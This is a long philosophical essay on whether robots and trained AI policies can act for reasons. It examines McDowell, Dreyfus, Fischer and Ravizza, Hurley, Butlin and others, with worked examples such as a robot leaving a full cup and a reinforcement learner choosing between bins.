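McDowell takes his vocabulary from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989). Sellars held that to credit someone with knowledge is to place her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say and criticise what others say. The natural sciences explain things differently, for instance by bringing them under laws. A sneeze can be explained in that way, but people aren't expected to justify sneezing. The Myth of the Given, in the form that matters here, is the idea that an event could justify a belief merely by happening to someone, in the way that a sneeze happens to someone.

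McDowell compares such an event to a dent in a wax tablet. An expert might work out from the dent what made it, and the fact that the dent has this shape would then be his reason for a belief. The dent itself is not a reason, and it would not become one if sophisticated physiology replaced the wax. In *Mind and World*, McDowell made the point in terms of blame. If an impact simply forces a belief on someone, nobody can blame her for holding it, but it does not follow that she is entitled to it. The numbers that a camera sends to a robot's policy seem very similar to such a dent. An engineer could inspect them and reason about the cup, but we would need a further argument to show that the robot could do so.

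McDowell's argument can be challenged at several points. Gareth Evans held that perception represents the world without using concepts. On this view, perception is more than a bare impact, but it isn't conceptual, as McDowell's conclusion requires. McDowell replies that only something conceptual can be rationally related to a judgement. The third step of his argument depends on this further assumption, and most of the later dispute has been about it.

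Donald Davidson rejected the first premise. He held that only a belief can justify another belief, and that experience merely causes some beliefs. McDowell objects that thinking would then have no rational contact with anything outside itself, and that Davidson never explains why the premise seems so obviously true to people.

Reliabilists count a belief as justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can cite anything in its favour. This is a serious objection about knowledge but a weaker one about acting for reasons, because a person's reason for acting cannot be a process she knows nothing about. The waiter's good eyesight may make him likely to be right about the cup, but if he acts for a reason at all, his reason is that the cup is full.

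### What "conceptual" means

McDowell uses "conceptual" as a technical term for capacities that belong to their possessor's ability to respond to reasons as such. It does not mean "in words" or "after some thought", which would make his conclusion absurd. A dog that runs from danger responds to something that is in fact a reason to run. A person can do the same, but she can also step back from the urge to run and ask whether this danger, here and now, is reason enough. McDowell thinks that people acquire the ability to ask this together with language.

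She need not use the ability every time. *Agent and Person*, a thesis chapter on the debate, quotes McDowell's example of a walker who turns right where a signpost points right. The walker does not first decide that the signpost gives her a reason. McDowell does not require her to reflect, saying "It is enough that one could." The only evidence that she turned for that reason may be that she can say afterwards, "There was a signpost pointing to the right." Her answer rules out other explanations, such as that she turned at random or misunderstood the sign.

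Dreyfus's evidence that attention ruins skill therefore doesn't count against McDowell's view. A baseball player who thinks about his arm in the middle of a throw is attending to the mechanics of his movement, whereas the walker later recalls why she turned. *Agent and Person* also points out that people have many beliefs they are not attending to, and nobody concludes that those beliefs are not mental.

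McDowell holds that a conceptual capacity can be at work, or "actualized", without being exercised. Judging is an exercise of such capacities, because the person makes up her own mind and is responsible for the result. Seeing is not up to her in that way, but when she sees a red cube, the cube brings into play her capacities for thinking of red things and of cubes, combined as they would be if she judged that a red cube was there. In a paper published with McDowell's lecture, Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter compares this to a film hero trained in martial arts. The proper use of the hero's skill is to beat up villains freely and responsibly, but after enough training the mere sight of a villain can set it off.

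Understanding speech is a more ordinary case. Someone who knows French and overhears two French speakers on a train understands them without deciding to, and usually cannot help it. This seems to answer Dreyfus's charge that McDowell confuses having a capacity with using it, though it does not prove that seeing a cup works the same way.

In the 1990s, McDowell held that an experience has the same content as a possible judgement, for example that there is a red cube in front of one. He gave this up in "Avoiding the Myth of the Given" (2008) in favour of what he calls intuitional content. On the new account, an experience presents the cube with its colour, shape and place all at once, not yet divided into things one might say. To make a judgement, the person has to pick out some aspect of what she sees, and she may have to find a word for it. In McDowell's own example, his experience makes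 a bird visible to him, and his ability to recognise cardinals lets him know, without inference, that it is a cardinal.

This means that the waiter sees a cup with a dark surface close to its rim. He can know at once that it is full because he can recognise full cups. Masters adds in *Beyond Mythology* that, on this account, a person's conceptual capacities can be at work even when she lacks the concepts to say what she sees, as long as her experience has a form she could come to use in thought and speech.

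The new account is more believable, since people do not seem to see the world as a list of statements. But it makes McDowell's view harder to distinguish from that of his opponents. Tim Crane has noted that many philosophers who think experience is not conceptual would agree that it presents things which people afterwards put into concepts. McDowell can answer that the capacity that unifies a judgement also unifies what a person sees, but it is unclear what observation could count for or against this. The change also makes the requirement look easier for a robot to meet, because a vision-language-action model turns an image into numbers that it can use to produce a description. On McDowell's account, however, a form that suits description matters only in someone who can respond to reasons as such.

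### Upbringing and openness

Philosophers have doubted that experiences can justify anything, partly because experiences are events in nature. McDowell thinks this doubt comes from confusing what is natural with what the natural sciences explain. He draws instead on Aristotle, who held that upbringing forms children's character, so that good habits become second nature. McDowell thinks that children who learn a language also learn to treat some things as reasons for others, and that this too becomes second nature. People can learn through an ordinary upbringing that a cup's being full is a reason to leave it where it is, even though no law of physics shows this.

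McDowell wants to avoid a view he calls rampant platonism. As the philosopher Maura Tumulty describes it, a rampant platonist takes reason to be something like a supernatural force, and so cannot explain how human beings manage to be rational or why they are responsible when they fail to be. For McDowell, having conceptual capacities is "our own special way of living an animal life". He uses this phrase to explain how reason can be natural in human beings, which leaves open whether reason could also arise in robots, which do not live an animal life.

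McDowell says much less about what an upbringing has to include. It leaves people with what he calls a standing obligation to reflect on their grip on the world, so it must involve more than acquiring habits. *Unbounded Naturalism* calls his account of this development slim and questions whether it can support the obligation. The gap becomes obvious when one asks whether training could count as a robot's upbringing, which his account does not settle. Like a child, the network acquires lasting dispositions from other people. But a child also learns that "because it would spill" answers the question "why did you leave it?", and that somebody may reject the answer. Recordings of joint movements contain no such exchanges. The text used to train a vision-language-action model contains many, but training the model to predict how people justify themselves is not obviously the same as teaching it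 to justify what it does.

The right kind of upbringing gives people what McDowell calls openness to the world. When all goes well, a person who looks at the cup has the fact itself in view and does not have to infer it from a picture in her head. Robert Brandom asked why McDowell's account needs experiences at all, since facts can already justify judgements and nerve impulses can cause them. McDowell answers that a fact can constrain a person's judgement only if it is available to her, and that having an experience, when nothing goes wrong, is having the fact available. He attributes the opposing view, that she has only an inner picture to infer from, to the assumption that a person's mental life goes on in some part of her, whether an immaterial soul or a brain.

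On this view, a camera need not cut a robot off from the world any more than a retina cuts off a person. Both are links in a causal chain. If anything has the cup in view, it is the whole robot, not one layer of its network. Engineers might find a set of numbers in a layer that rises and falls with the level of the coffee, but those numbers would be just another causal effect of the coffee, not a view of the cup.

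### The cat and the hole in the wall

According to Cumming's *Conceptualism and Practical Significance* (2019), Dreyfus thought that conceptual capacities depend on the skills of his "ground floor". McDowell thinks this view rests on a "quick argument": adults share basic perception and bodily skills with other animals, other animals are not rational, and so these abilities cannot be rational in adults either.

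When a cat and a woman each go through a hole in a wall, both respond to the same affordance, a gap wide enough to fit through. McDowell accepts that this description fits both, but he denies that it has to be the whole truth about either of them. The woman's movement may also be her rationality at work. Similarly, a woman who signs a contract agrees to its terms, although a child copying her signature may make identical marks without agreeing to anything.

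McDowell borrows a contrast from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who studied with Heidegger. An animal inhabits an environment, which confronts it with problems and opportunities set by its needs. A person does too, but she also has a world, which includes things she can know about even if she has no use for them. For her, it is a fact that the hole is wide enough. She can mention it to a friend who is looking for a way out, or consider that the hole leads into a neighbour's garden and stay where she is. McDowell adds that such a fact can itself be a solicitation. He therefore holds that she can be drawn through the hole and also go through it because it is wide enough, whereas Dreyfus treats these as alternatives.

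McDowell's reply defeats the quick argument, since sharing a description with a cat doesn't show that the woman and the cat have the same capacities. But the reply shows only that upbringing could transform how adults perceive. It gives no reason to think that upbringing does this rather than adding a new ability to an old kind of perception. McDowell depends on the argument about the Given to provide that reason.

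*Agent and Person* uses that argument against Dreyfus. Dreyfus says that solicitations form the background from which people step back to reason. If solicitations are mere attractions and repulsions, this looks like another attempt to derive reasons from bare impacts. Dreyfus could reply that a solicitation can mislead someone, so it is already more than an impact. But he admitted that he had to explain how absorbed experience turns into experience of objects with properties that people can think about.

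Infants are a harder case for McDowell than cats, because infants grow into the adults he describes. At some age a child crawls through the hole roughly as a cat would, and a few years later she goes through it as a rational agent. McDowell need not say exactly when this happens, because a gradual change can still end in a difference of kind, as when a tadpole becomes a frog. But if the change is gradual, there must be a period in which it is partly true that the child responds to reasons as such, and McDowell says little about how to describe her during that period.

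A robot that goes through the hole as smoothly as the woman gives no more evidence of rationality than the cat does. But the fact that a simpler machine could make the same movement does not by itself show that the robot lacks rationality.

### Catching a Frisbee

In *Mind and World*, McDowell wrote that limb movements without concepts are "mere happenings, not expressions of agency". As Cumming reports, he later described intentional action as realising a concept of a thing to do. In his example, a skilled Frisbee catcher realises the concept of catching this, where "this" picks out the Frisbee in front of her. She does not do it by realising further concepts, such as moving two steps left and raising a hand to shoulder height. According to McDowell, a dog may well be better at catching the Frisbee, but it realises no practical concept when it does so.

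The difference is what else the catcher can do with the concept. She can have a reason to catch the Frisbee, such as keeping the game going, and she can decide against catching it because her wrist hurts. Her reasons bear on her movements because the movements make up the catch, so she needs no separate reason for the angle of her elbow.

McDowell also says that action has the form of an "I do", much as Kant said that an "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's thoughts. He means that the catcher's relation to what she does is essentially first-personal. Dreyfus took the phrase to suggest a small observer who watches the catch and claims credit for it. *Agent and Person* illustrates McDowell's point by contrast with alien hand syndrome, a neurological disorder in which a patient's hand may grasp things that she has no intention of grasping. The patient has to look to find out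 what the hand is doing. The catcher doesn't need to look to know that she is catching a Frisbee, however absorbed she is.

Dreyfus prefers to say that in absorbed action the body responds. McDowell complains that this leaves too many person-like things, the person and also her body. He thinks the real myth is the disembodied intellect, and that Dreyfus himself is captive to it. According to McDowell, only someone who assumes that reason works from a distance would conclude that it is absent from a body absorbed in what it is doing. Dreyfus eventually apologised for reading McDowell as if a mind at its best were detached from activity, but he still denied that any "I" is present when absorption is complete.

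### "To get him out"

On McDowell's account, Chuck Knoblauch at his best understood what he was doing and why, even without attending to it. He threw to first base because he wanted the runner out. McDowell makes the same claim about a chess master under time pressure, who can explain a move after making it. Both players are too busy to reflect during the game, but they can give their reasons without having done so.

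One reviewer of the essays Schear edited finds answers like "To get him out" banal. That answer explains why Knoblauch threw to first base, but not why he let go of the ball at that instant or how he adjusted to a bad bounce. That fine sensitivity distinguishes him from an amateur with exactly the same reason. If Dreyfus is right, a more detailed explanation after the game would reconstruct what guided the throw rather than report it.

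The objection is a good one, and McDowell already concedes part of it in the Frisbee example. If the catcher realises no concept of her elbow's angle, her practical concepts do not settle that angle. McDowell might mean only that every intentional movement belongs to some action that the agent knows about and could justify. Dreyfus comes close to granting this when he allows that people have reasons for their overall actions. Alternatively, McDowell might mean that the fine adjustments themselves draw on conceptual capacities, but "to get him out" does not support that claim.

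McDowell can defend the stronger claim by pointing out that someone who sees a shade of colour they have no name for can still think of it as "that shade" and remember it for a while. A pitcher might similarly think of throwing "like this". But this works only for things that a person can single out. Cricket batsmen who wrongly believe that they watch the ball all the way cannot single out the eye movements that help them hit it. Taylor Carman gives the example of conversation, in which people respond to each other's tempo and mood, and to how long a turn has lasted, though few could say exactly what they are responding to.

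Cumming's compromise seems to be the most defensible version of McDowell's view. He accepts that bodily skill guides movement in its own way, but argues that it can do so correctly or incorrectly only as part of an action for which the agent has concepts. For example, lengthening one's stride is a good adjustment when running to catch a bus but a mistake when pretending not to be in a hurry. So the agent's reasons help determine what counts as doing well, while her skill guides the detailed movements. This doesn't explain each adjustment, and it hardly justifies McDowell's claim that rationality permeates everything people do.

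### What the robot would need

The reviewer's objection barely affects the waiter's case. When asked why he left the cup, he says "it was full", and that is specific enough because he needs no reason for the exact path of his hand. By McDowell's standard, he left the cup because it was full as long as his capacity to recognise that reason was at work in what he did, even if he was thinking about his bus home.

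Reliable detection gives a robot only part of this. The float valve in a toilet cistern stops the water when the tank is full, and it may do so without error for thirty years, but nobody thinks that the tank's being full is the valve's reason for closing. A policy that recognises full cups of any shape, in any light, is a far better detector. That does not bring it closer to responding to reasons as such, because errors were not what kept the valve from doing so.

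To have the concept of being full, in McDowell's sense, the robot would have to be able to use it in other judgements. It could judge, for example, that this cup was full a minute ago, or that the jug is not full although the cup is. McDowell follows Sellars in holding that people's observations support their other beliefs and also depend on them. The waiter knows roughly what coffee looks like and how light falls on it. If somebody told him that the café used joke cups with painted surfaces, he could doubt what he seemed to see. A detector can feed its results to other parts of a robot without those results depending on the other parts in turn.

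The robot would also have to be able to recognise the fact that the cup is full as a reason to leave it, and to ask whether that reason is a good one. A penalty for spills during training may help explain why the robot leaves full cups, but it doesn't give the robot a reason that it can weigh against the danger of leaving the cup on a collapsing table, or question when a spill would do no harm.

A layered system's upper model can use the word "full" in any number of sentences and can discuss whether a spill would matter, which the valve and the policy cannot do. But if it only comments on an independent policy, the robot does not meet McDowell's condition that "it is enough that one could". Suppose somebody connects a language model to the cistern. The model could correctly explain that the valve closed because the tank was full and that the bathroom would otherwise have flooded. This would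 still not be the valve's reason for closing, because the model's grasp of floods played no part in the closing. The walker at the signpost could reflect and is also the one who turns, and McDowell takes the same capacities to be at work in her reflection and her turning. A robot would have to be like her in this respect.

McDowell says that rational capacities are at work in perception and action, which goes beyond saying that others may assess the result. Joseph Rouse's reading leaves out this stronger claim. He suggests that McDowell and Dreyfus are answering different questions, and that McDowell is concerned only with whether it is appropriate to assess what people do by rational standards, not with what goes on while they do it. On that reading, the robot might qualify if people could sensibly criticise it for leaving the wrong cup.

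McDowell gives no reason to think that a machine could never meet his conditions, but he also gives no procedure for finding out whether one has. The walker's later answer is good evidence that she responded to a reason at the signpost because nobody doubts that she can respond to reasons in general. That general ability is in dispute for a robot, so the same answer from a robot would be weaker evidence. McDowell allows that the dog that runs from danger responds to a reason without responding to it as such. A robot might do the same, but he says little about how animals or machines might differ in how well they do this.

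## Reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree

McDowell's dog would have stayed where it was if there had been no danger. Several philosophers start from this kind of dependence on reasons and ask how far it extends and in how many kinds of situation. For them, responding to reasons as such is the upper end of a range rather than the minimum. If they are right, experiments could help establish how far a robot responds to reasons.

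The float valve in a cistern is an obvious problem for views that treat reasons-responsiveness as a matter of degree, because the valve, like a dog, would have behaved differently in other circumstances, such as when the tank was half empty. Anyone who holds such a view must either find something in the dog that the valve lacks or accept that the valve responds to reasons to the lowest degree.

### Receptivity and reactivity

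The best-known version of reasons-responsiveness comes from Fischer and Ravizza's (1998) theory of moral responsibility. They hold that a person has the control that responsibility requires if her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. Their term "mechanism" means the process that actually leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. To test whether it responds to reasons, they hold it fixed and ask what it would have led to if the reasons had been different. For the robot and the full cup, the process to hold fixed is the policy working normally. What the safety cut-out would have done is irrelevant unless the cut-out actually stopped the arm.

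Strong and weak reasons-responsiveness differ in how well the process must track reasons. Under the strong version, a person would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise whenever there was one, and would act on it. Fischer and Ravizza think this asks too much. Someone who knows she should stop drinking but pours another glass doesn't meet this standard, yet she may well be responsible for pouring. The weak version requires only one possible situation in which she would do otherwise for a sufficient reason. This asks too little, because of what *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, following Fischer and Ravizza, calls the problem of strange patterns. For example, a robot might leave a cup in place when the coffee is two centimetres below the rim but pick up any fuller cup. It would pass the weak test because it responds to a reason at one level of coffee, but nobody would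 say it understood why full cups should be left in place.

Fischer and Ravizza's solution is to separate receptivity, the ability to recognise the reasons that there are, from reactivity, the ability to choose and act on the reasons one recognises. They demand more receptivity than reactivity. A responsible person must recognise reasons in a regular pattern that others can understand, but it is enough that she would act on a sufficient reason in some situation. The drinker qualifies if she clearly sees the reasons against another glass and would put the bottle away to, say, drive her child to hospital.

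The distinction helps diagnose faults in robots. If a layered system's upper model outputs "the cup is full, leave it" and the arm lifts the cup anyway, the fault resembles the drinker's. A robot that leaves every cup it registers as full, but fails to register a full cup of iced coffee as full, has a gap in something like receptivity. A single success rate wouldn't distinguish these faults, which need different repairs.

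But Fischer and Ravizza wrote about human adults, whose ability to recognise reasons nobody doubts. Experiments can show that a robot discriminates between situations in the pattern that the reasons would require, but it is disputed whether this amounts to recognising the reasons. The same caution applies to Sekatskaya's claim in *Against Coercion* (2026) that current reasoning models have weak reasons-responsiveness, a standard that Fischer and Ravizza thought too low for responsibility.

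Fischer and Ravizza's other condition, that the mechanism be the agent's own, is meant to exclude people whom somebody else is controlling. According to *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that direct and immediate manipulation removes responsibility, but that design confined to the beginning of an agent's life does not. By that standard, a robot would lose ownership of its mechanism if an operator controlled it remotely, but not merely because its weights came from a laboratory. Fischer and Ravizza also expect a person to take responsibility for the mechanism by coming to see herself as the source of what it leads her to do. Nothing in the training of a policy obviously corresponds to this.

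### Islands of practical rationality

Susan Hurley's *Making sense of animals* is about acting for reasons in general and sets responsibility aside. She thinks an agent can have a reason to act without being able to use it in every situation. An animal's reasons, for example, may be bound to one kind of situation, which gives it "islands of practical rationality" instead of a continuous space of reasons. In her view, philosophers have overintellectualised the mind by taking reasons for belief as their model. Because a belief can serve as a premise in any number of inferences, that model makes it natural to assume that whoever has a reason can use it anywhere.

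Hurley's example is a monkey that has seen A dominate B and B dominate C, and treats A as dominant over C without having seen them together. The same monkey might be unable to infer that tree A has more fruit than tree C after comparing each with tree B. The inferences have the same form, but evolution may have supplied the ability only where it was most valuable. Hurley claims only that this is possible. If it is, the monkey acts for a reason when it defers to A, although it lacks the general concept of one thing exceeding another.

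She counts a reason as the animal's own only if two conditions hold. The first, which she calls holism, is that the animal's behavior depends on its aims and perceptions together, so that it can try different means to one end or use one means for different ends. The second is that the animal can make mistakes, which requires a difference between pursuing one aim badly and pursuing another well. If a robot carries off a full cup and spills it, for example, something has to determine whether it was trying to avoid a spill and failed, or trying to remove everything from the table and succeeded.

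A thermostat has a simple kind of holism, since it does different things at different temperatures to reach the same setting. But its dispositions alone don't determine whether it is mistaken about one target or correct about another. Hurley thinks a system can make mistakes only if it has more elaborate control, such as predicting the results of alternatives before trying them, and a function that comes from evolution or culture. She concedes that she has no conclusive argument for this. She adds that human concepts don't solve the problem either, since people who reason correctly about status but badly about fruit might likewise be following a rule that applies only to status.

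Experiments on rats show why flexibility has more than one dimension. Rats keep going to a place where food usually appears, even when going there makes experimenters withhold the food. They also press levers for food, but they press less when pressing no longer produces any. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson concluded that lever pressing can be intentional and that the approach is not. But when experimenters make sugar unattractive by pairing it with nausea, the rats' approach declines at once, whereas their lever pressing declines only after they have encountered the sugar again.

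Sheba, a chimpanzee in Sarah Boysen's laboratory, had to point at one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the dish she pointed at, and she got the other. She kept pointing at the larger amount and so got the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already knew, she immediately began pointing at the smaller number. When the sweets came back, she went back to pointing at the larger amount. Hurley suggests that the symbols made a reason available to her that was not available when she faced the food.

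The rival explanation is that Sheba had the reason all along but could not stop herself from reaching for the sweets. A later experiment offered five chimpanzees a numeral in one dish and sweets in the other. Sweets should be harder to resist when the alternative is a numeral than when it is a few sweets, yet three of the chimpanzees did as well as they had with numerals alone. This favours Hurley's reading, though not conclusively, and she says that her argument does not depend on how such experiments turn out.

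The idea of islands suits learned policies fairly well. A robot might leave full cups on tables but carry off full cups from windowsills. For McDowell, that inconsistency would be evidence that the robot lacks the concept of being full. For Hurley, the robot could still have a reason that applies to cups on tables, provided it meets her other conditions. She also denies that the machinery inside an animal must have the same structure as its reasons. Even if a neural network were an "interpretatively inscrutable bowl of spaghetti", she writes, that would not threaten rationality. So on her view, failing to find a tidy reason among a policy's weights would not show that the robot had none.

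If one photograph of one cup could count as a context, every detector would have its own island of rationality. Hurley requires some ability to generalise, but doesn't say how much, and she allows that others might prefer to call that ability a rudimentary concept. In *Charting control-space*, a reply to *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003), where Hurley first made her case, Kim Sterelny agrees that there is a great deal between a reflex and a full intentional agent. But he doubts that everyday psychological concepts are the right ones for describing that range. A roboticist could have the same doubt. Once she knows which changes in the scene alter the robot's movements, she may see little to gain by asking which of them were its reasons.

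### Does it matter how the robot learned?

Patrick Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, begins with the more basic question of which machines are agents. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but that systems trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with its correct output, are not. Imitation training is supervised learning, so his claim applies to most of the robots discussed here.

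Butlin builds on the work of Fred Dretske, who held that a system acts when an internal state tracks something in its surroundings and the system has learned to respond to that state partly because of what it tracks. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets qualifies. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also qualifies, even though it pursues no goal when it labels a picture. Training connected patterns inside AlexNet to the label "panda" because those patterns track pandas.

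What the classifier lacks, according to Butlin, is sensitivity to instrumental value, that is, to what its outputs lead to. During its training, the label it gave to one picture had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, each output changes the situation and so affects which rewards the system can reach. Suppose a chair stands between a robot and a cup. Moving the chair earns nothing, and fetching the cup afterwards earns 1. In Q-learning, the method that Butlin uses as his main example, the system stores a value for each action in each situation and adjusts it towards

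r + γ × (value of the best action in the next situation)

If γ is 0.9, the value of fetching the cup approaches 1, and the value of moving the chair approaches 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The robot learns to move the chair because doing so leads to the cup. Butlin thinks this makes it an agent, and that it remains one after engineers freeze its weights, because its movements still result from the right kind of process.

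Butlin applies the same reasoning to mimics. Engineers could record everything that a reinforcement learner does and train a second network to reproduce it. The copy might behave identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training did not depend on the consequences of its behaviour. A policy trained on demonstrations is also a mimic, but it copies a human operator. When the policy is in use, the robot's movements change what its camera records next, but the training took no account of the effects of the robot's own movements.

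If Butlin is right, the robots that Black and colleagues trained by imitation did not act when they tidied unfamiliar kitchens, and so did not act for reasons, whereas Swift, which could only fly through gates, did act. Butlin's distinction does not depend on how capable a machine is. Many robots are hard to place in either of his categories. π0.7, for example, was trained to reproduce recorded movements, which is supervised learning. But its recordings carried quality scores, which reflected how well each attempt went. Consequences therefore entered the training indirectly, and Butlin's account doesn't make clear whether that is enough for π0.7 to count as acting.

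Other engineers train a robot by imitation first, then add reinforcement learning. Butlin holds that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning explains more of what they do. Such a robot might therefore act as an agent when it closes its gripper, a movement refined by trial and error, but only imitate its operators when it reaches for the cup.

The view is hardest to accept when two robots have the same weights, but one was trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement. They would leave the same cups and respond identically to every test, yet Butlin accepts that only one would be an agent. He compares a history of learning to natural selection, which gives the heart its function and so makes it possible for a heart to malfunction. This comparison is a good reason to consult a robot's history when asking what it is supposed to do, but a weaker reason to think that the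 cup being full could explain one robot's movement and not its twin's.

Christian List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a test that the twins would pass or fail together. He asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as having goals and beliefs, choosing between alternatives, and controlling what it does through those beliefs and goals. If we do, he thinks we should count it as making choices. A system made of mindless parts can still pass, since people are made of cells. For List, a good explanation of this kind can be evidence that a system chooses, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but whether the system chooses does not depend on the observer.

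For the cup, the test is whether "it took the cup to be full and was avoiding a spill" explains more than "it does what operators did in similar scenes". The goal-based explanation is justified if the robot also slows down with a bowl of soup, leaves a brimming vase where it is, and carries the full cup once somebody puts a lid on it. But if it leaves full cups and then tips the soup, the imitation explanation is better because it also predicts the failure.

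Butlin argues against judging a system only by what it is like now. AlexNet and a network that has learned to play Atari games both compute an output from an input with hardly any reasoning in between, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons, and he thinks we can learn this only from their histories. A defender of List could answer that a goal helps to explain a sequence of moves in a game but adds nothing to the statement that AlexNet classifies pictures. That seems right for these examples, but the two approaches can give opposite answers for a robot trained by imitation, whose sequences of movements do lead to a result.

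### Looking ahead, and the case of the two bins

Butlin also argues, in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), that a reinforcement learner that uses a model of its environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. R-Max, an algorithm he had discussed a year earlier, searches in this way. It keeps one table of the likely results of each action and another of the expected reward in each situation. Before acting, it works through possible sequences of actions a fixed number of steps ahead and takes the first step of the best one.

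This view is attractive because, when such a system moves the chair, its representation of reaching the cup helps select the movement, whereas the Q-learner selects it using only a number. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) goes further and treats the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions as essential to agency itself, which would exclude simple Q-learners that Butlin counts as agents.

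An invented example shows the difference. A robot can fetch parts from a left bin or a right bin. It has stored a value of 0.8 for the left and 0.5 for the right, and always goes to the bin with the higher value. One morning the left bin contains nothing but scrap, so every trip there now earns 0. After each trip the robot updates the value with a learning rate of 0.1:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

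Each failure gives a reward of 0, so the update multiplies the left bin's value by 0.9. The value falls from 0.8 to 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.52 and, after the fifth failure, 0.8 × 0.9⁵ = 0.47. This is below the right bin's 0.5, so the robot switches to the right bin. A second robot plans each trip from a record of what the bins contain. When somebody tells it that the left bin holds scrap, it compares 0 with 0.5 and goes to the right bin without having to fail first.

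The planner chooses based on its current estimate of the left bin's value. The other robot chooses based on a running summary of past rewards, which doesn't include the fact that made the left bin worth visiting. The two therefore differ in how they respond to a reason. The planner can change its choice when it learns about the scrap, whereas the other robot has to experience the consequences first.

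But the number of failures before a switch does not measure reasons-responsiveness. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stored value would drop to 0.4 after one failure, and the robot would switch almost as fast as the planner. The planner also had an advantage because it was given the information directly. If it had to correct its record from experience at a rate of 0.1, it too would need five failures. And if engineers had fixed the stored values before putting the robot to work, the robot would keep visiting the scrap indefinitely.

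An immediate switch also doesn't prove that a system is pursuing a goal. The rats' approach to the sugar declined at once, but Heyes and Dickinson did not count that approach as intentional. A one-line program that uses the other bin when told that one is worthless could also pass the test. A test that distinguishes a planner from this program would have to vary the goal as well as the facts. On a day when the factory wants scrap, a robot that weighs outcomes should respond to the same news by going to the left bin, while the program would still go to the right one.

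Even then, Butlin would not infer agency from the example alone. As described, the robot's choice of bin doesn't change the situation it faces next, and he denies that systems built only for problems of this kind are generally agents. He also denies that planners are agents when their programmers supply the whole model, because such planners have learned nothing. A planner that passed every version of the test might still be unable to treat the scrap as a reason and ask whether it was a good one.

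### Habits, skills and profiles

In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Victoria McGeer compare the robot's abilities with habits and intelligent capacities, or skills, two kinds of human ability that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished. Both take practice, unlike dispositions such as the fragility of glass. A habit, such as tying shoelaces, yields much the same performance each time. Someone exercising a skill, such as mountaineering, adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones and stays alert for trouble. Ryle's expert is therefore still learning, unlike Dreyfus's, who has stopped monitoring his own performance.

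Kasirzadeh and McGeer connect skill, as distinct from habit, with behaviour that is "reason-governed, and not simply reason-conforming". A habit can conform to reasons, since looking both ways before crossing a road is sensible even when done without thinking. But a skilled person has some grasp of which features of the situation make her performance go well or badly, so she can look out for them in unfamiliar conditions, learn from other people's criticism, and explain what she did.

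Reinforcement learners fit neither category neatly, and Kasirzadeh and McGeer propose a third kind of ability, which they call blended. It differs from human ability in four respects:

- **Acquisition.** People learn in varied settings from teachers who anticipate their errors. A system may learn from training data in which nobody can easily tell which features it relies on, but engineers can copy what it has learned to another machine in one go.
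- **Maintenance.** A pianist gets worse without practice, while a trained network stays much the same.
- **Reliability.** Fatigue and nerves do not affect a network, but small departures from its training conditions can make it fail where no person would.
- **Adaptability.** A competent driver soon gets used to an unfamiliar car or to driving on the other side of the road. Simpler systems cannot do this, and more advanced ones often need further training.

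A robot can therefore exceed human skill in its range of movements and yet cope with surprises in a way that is closer to habit. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether any such system responds to reasons. They think it plausible that the difference is one of degree, and that sufficiently complex sensitivity would require a system to represent its reasons explicitly. The second suggestion needs more support, because the rats adjusted their lever pressing to its results and nobody supposes that they could state why.

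A single scale from valve to waiter is too simple if abilities differ in several respects at once. A profile of the separate abilities is more informative than a total score. Joyce Chai and Peter Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated 2026) describes agency by seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representing its surroundings, its own state and its options; having goals; assigning expected values to its options; selecting and initiating behaviour on that basis; planning and monitoring sequences of actions; learning when results differ from expectations; and doing all this without outside control.

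Chai and Railton give a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner as examples of low profiles. The larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. The vacuum cleaner maps a room by moving around it, checks for dust from time to time, and switches itself on when there is enough dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either has some claim to being an agent, as long as we remember how limited their profiles are.

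On this scheme, a walking policy responds in fine detail to its own tilt and joint angles, but it makes no plans and someone else sets its speed. A layered system plans and monitors its progress, though the monitoring can be uneven, as when Astra had trouble telling whether a step had succeeded. Asking which of the two is more of an agent overall would be pointless. None of the seven capacities is the ability to recognise a reason, and Chai and Railton place self-reflection and self-regulation by norms among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. A robot could therefore score well on all seven, and McDowell's question would still be unanswered.

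### Do smoke detectors have reasons?

Critics mainly object that a system's behaviour can vary with reasons without the system recognising them. Eliot Watkins's *Reasons for Non-Agents* (2025) makes this objection harder to avoid, although its own topic is what reasons apply to. Watkins argues that there are reasons for smoke detectors to sound when smoke reaches them and for Venus flytraps to close around their prey, whereas philosophers usually assume that only agents can have normative reasons. If he is right, a working smoke detector sounds when it has a reason to and stays quiet when it doesn't, without recognising any reasons.

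One can object that the reasons are really ours, because we are the ones who would burn. That may be true of the detector, but it is less convincing for the flytrap, which closes for its own nourishment. Either way, what each does still matches what counts in favour of doing it, but that match alone can't make something act for a reason.

One reply open to defenders of degrees is to accept that a smoke detector responds to reasons, but only to the lowest degree. Chai and Railton similarly grant a motion-sensitive light switch the most basic dimension of agency, and add that nobody thinks this amounts to much. The drawback is that we then learn almost nothing about a robot by hearing that it responds to reasons to some degree, unless we also hear what degree.

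The other reply is to require more than a match between response and reason. Burnt toast sets off a smoke detector just as a fire does, so by Fischer and Ravizza's standard the detector is only crudely sensitive to the reason. It has one response and cannot look for another way to wake the household, so it lacks the holism Hurley requires. It has learned nothing, so Butlin would not call it an agent. These requirements exclude the detector for good reasons, and a robot could meet many of them.

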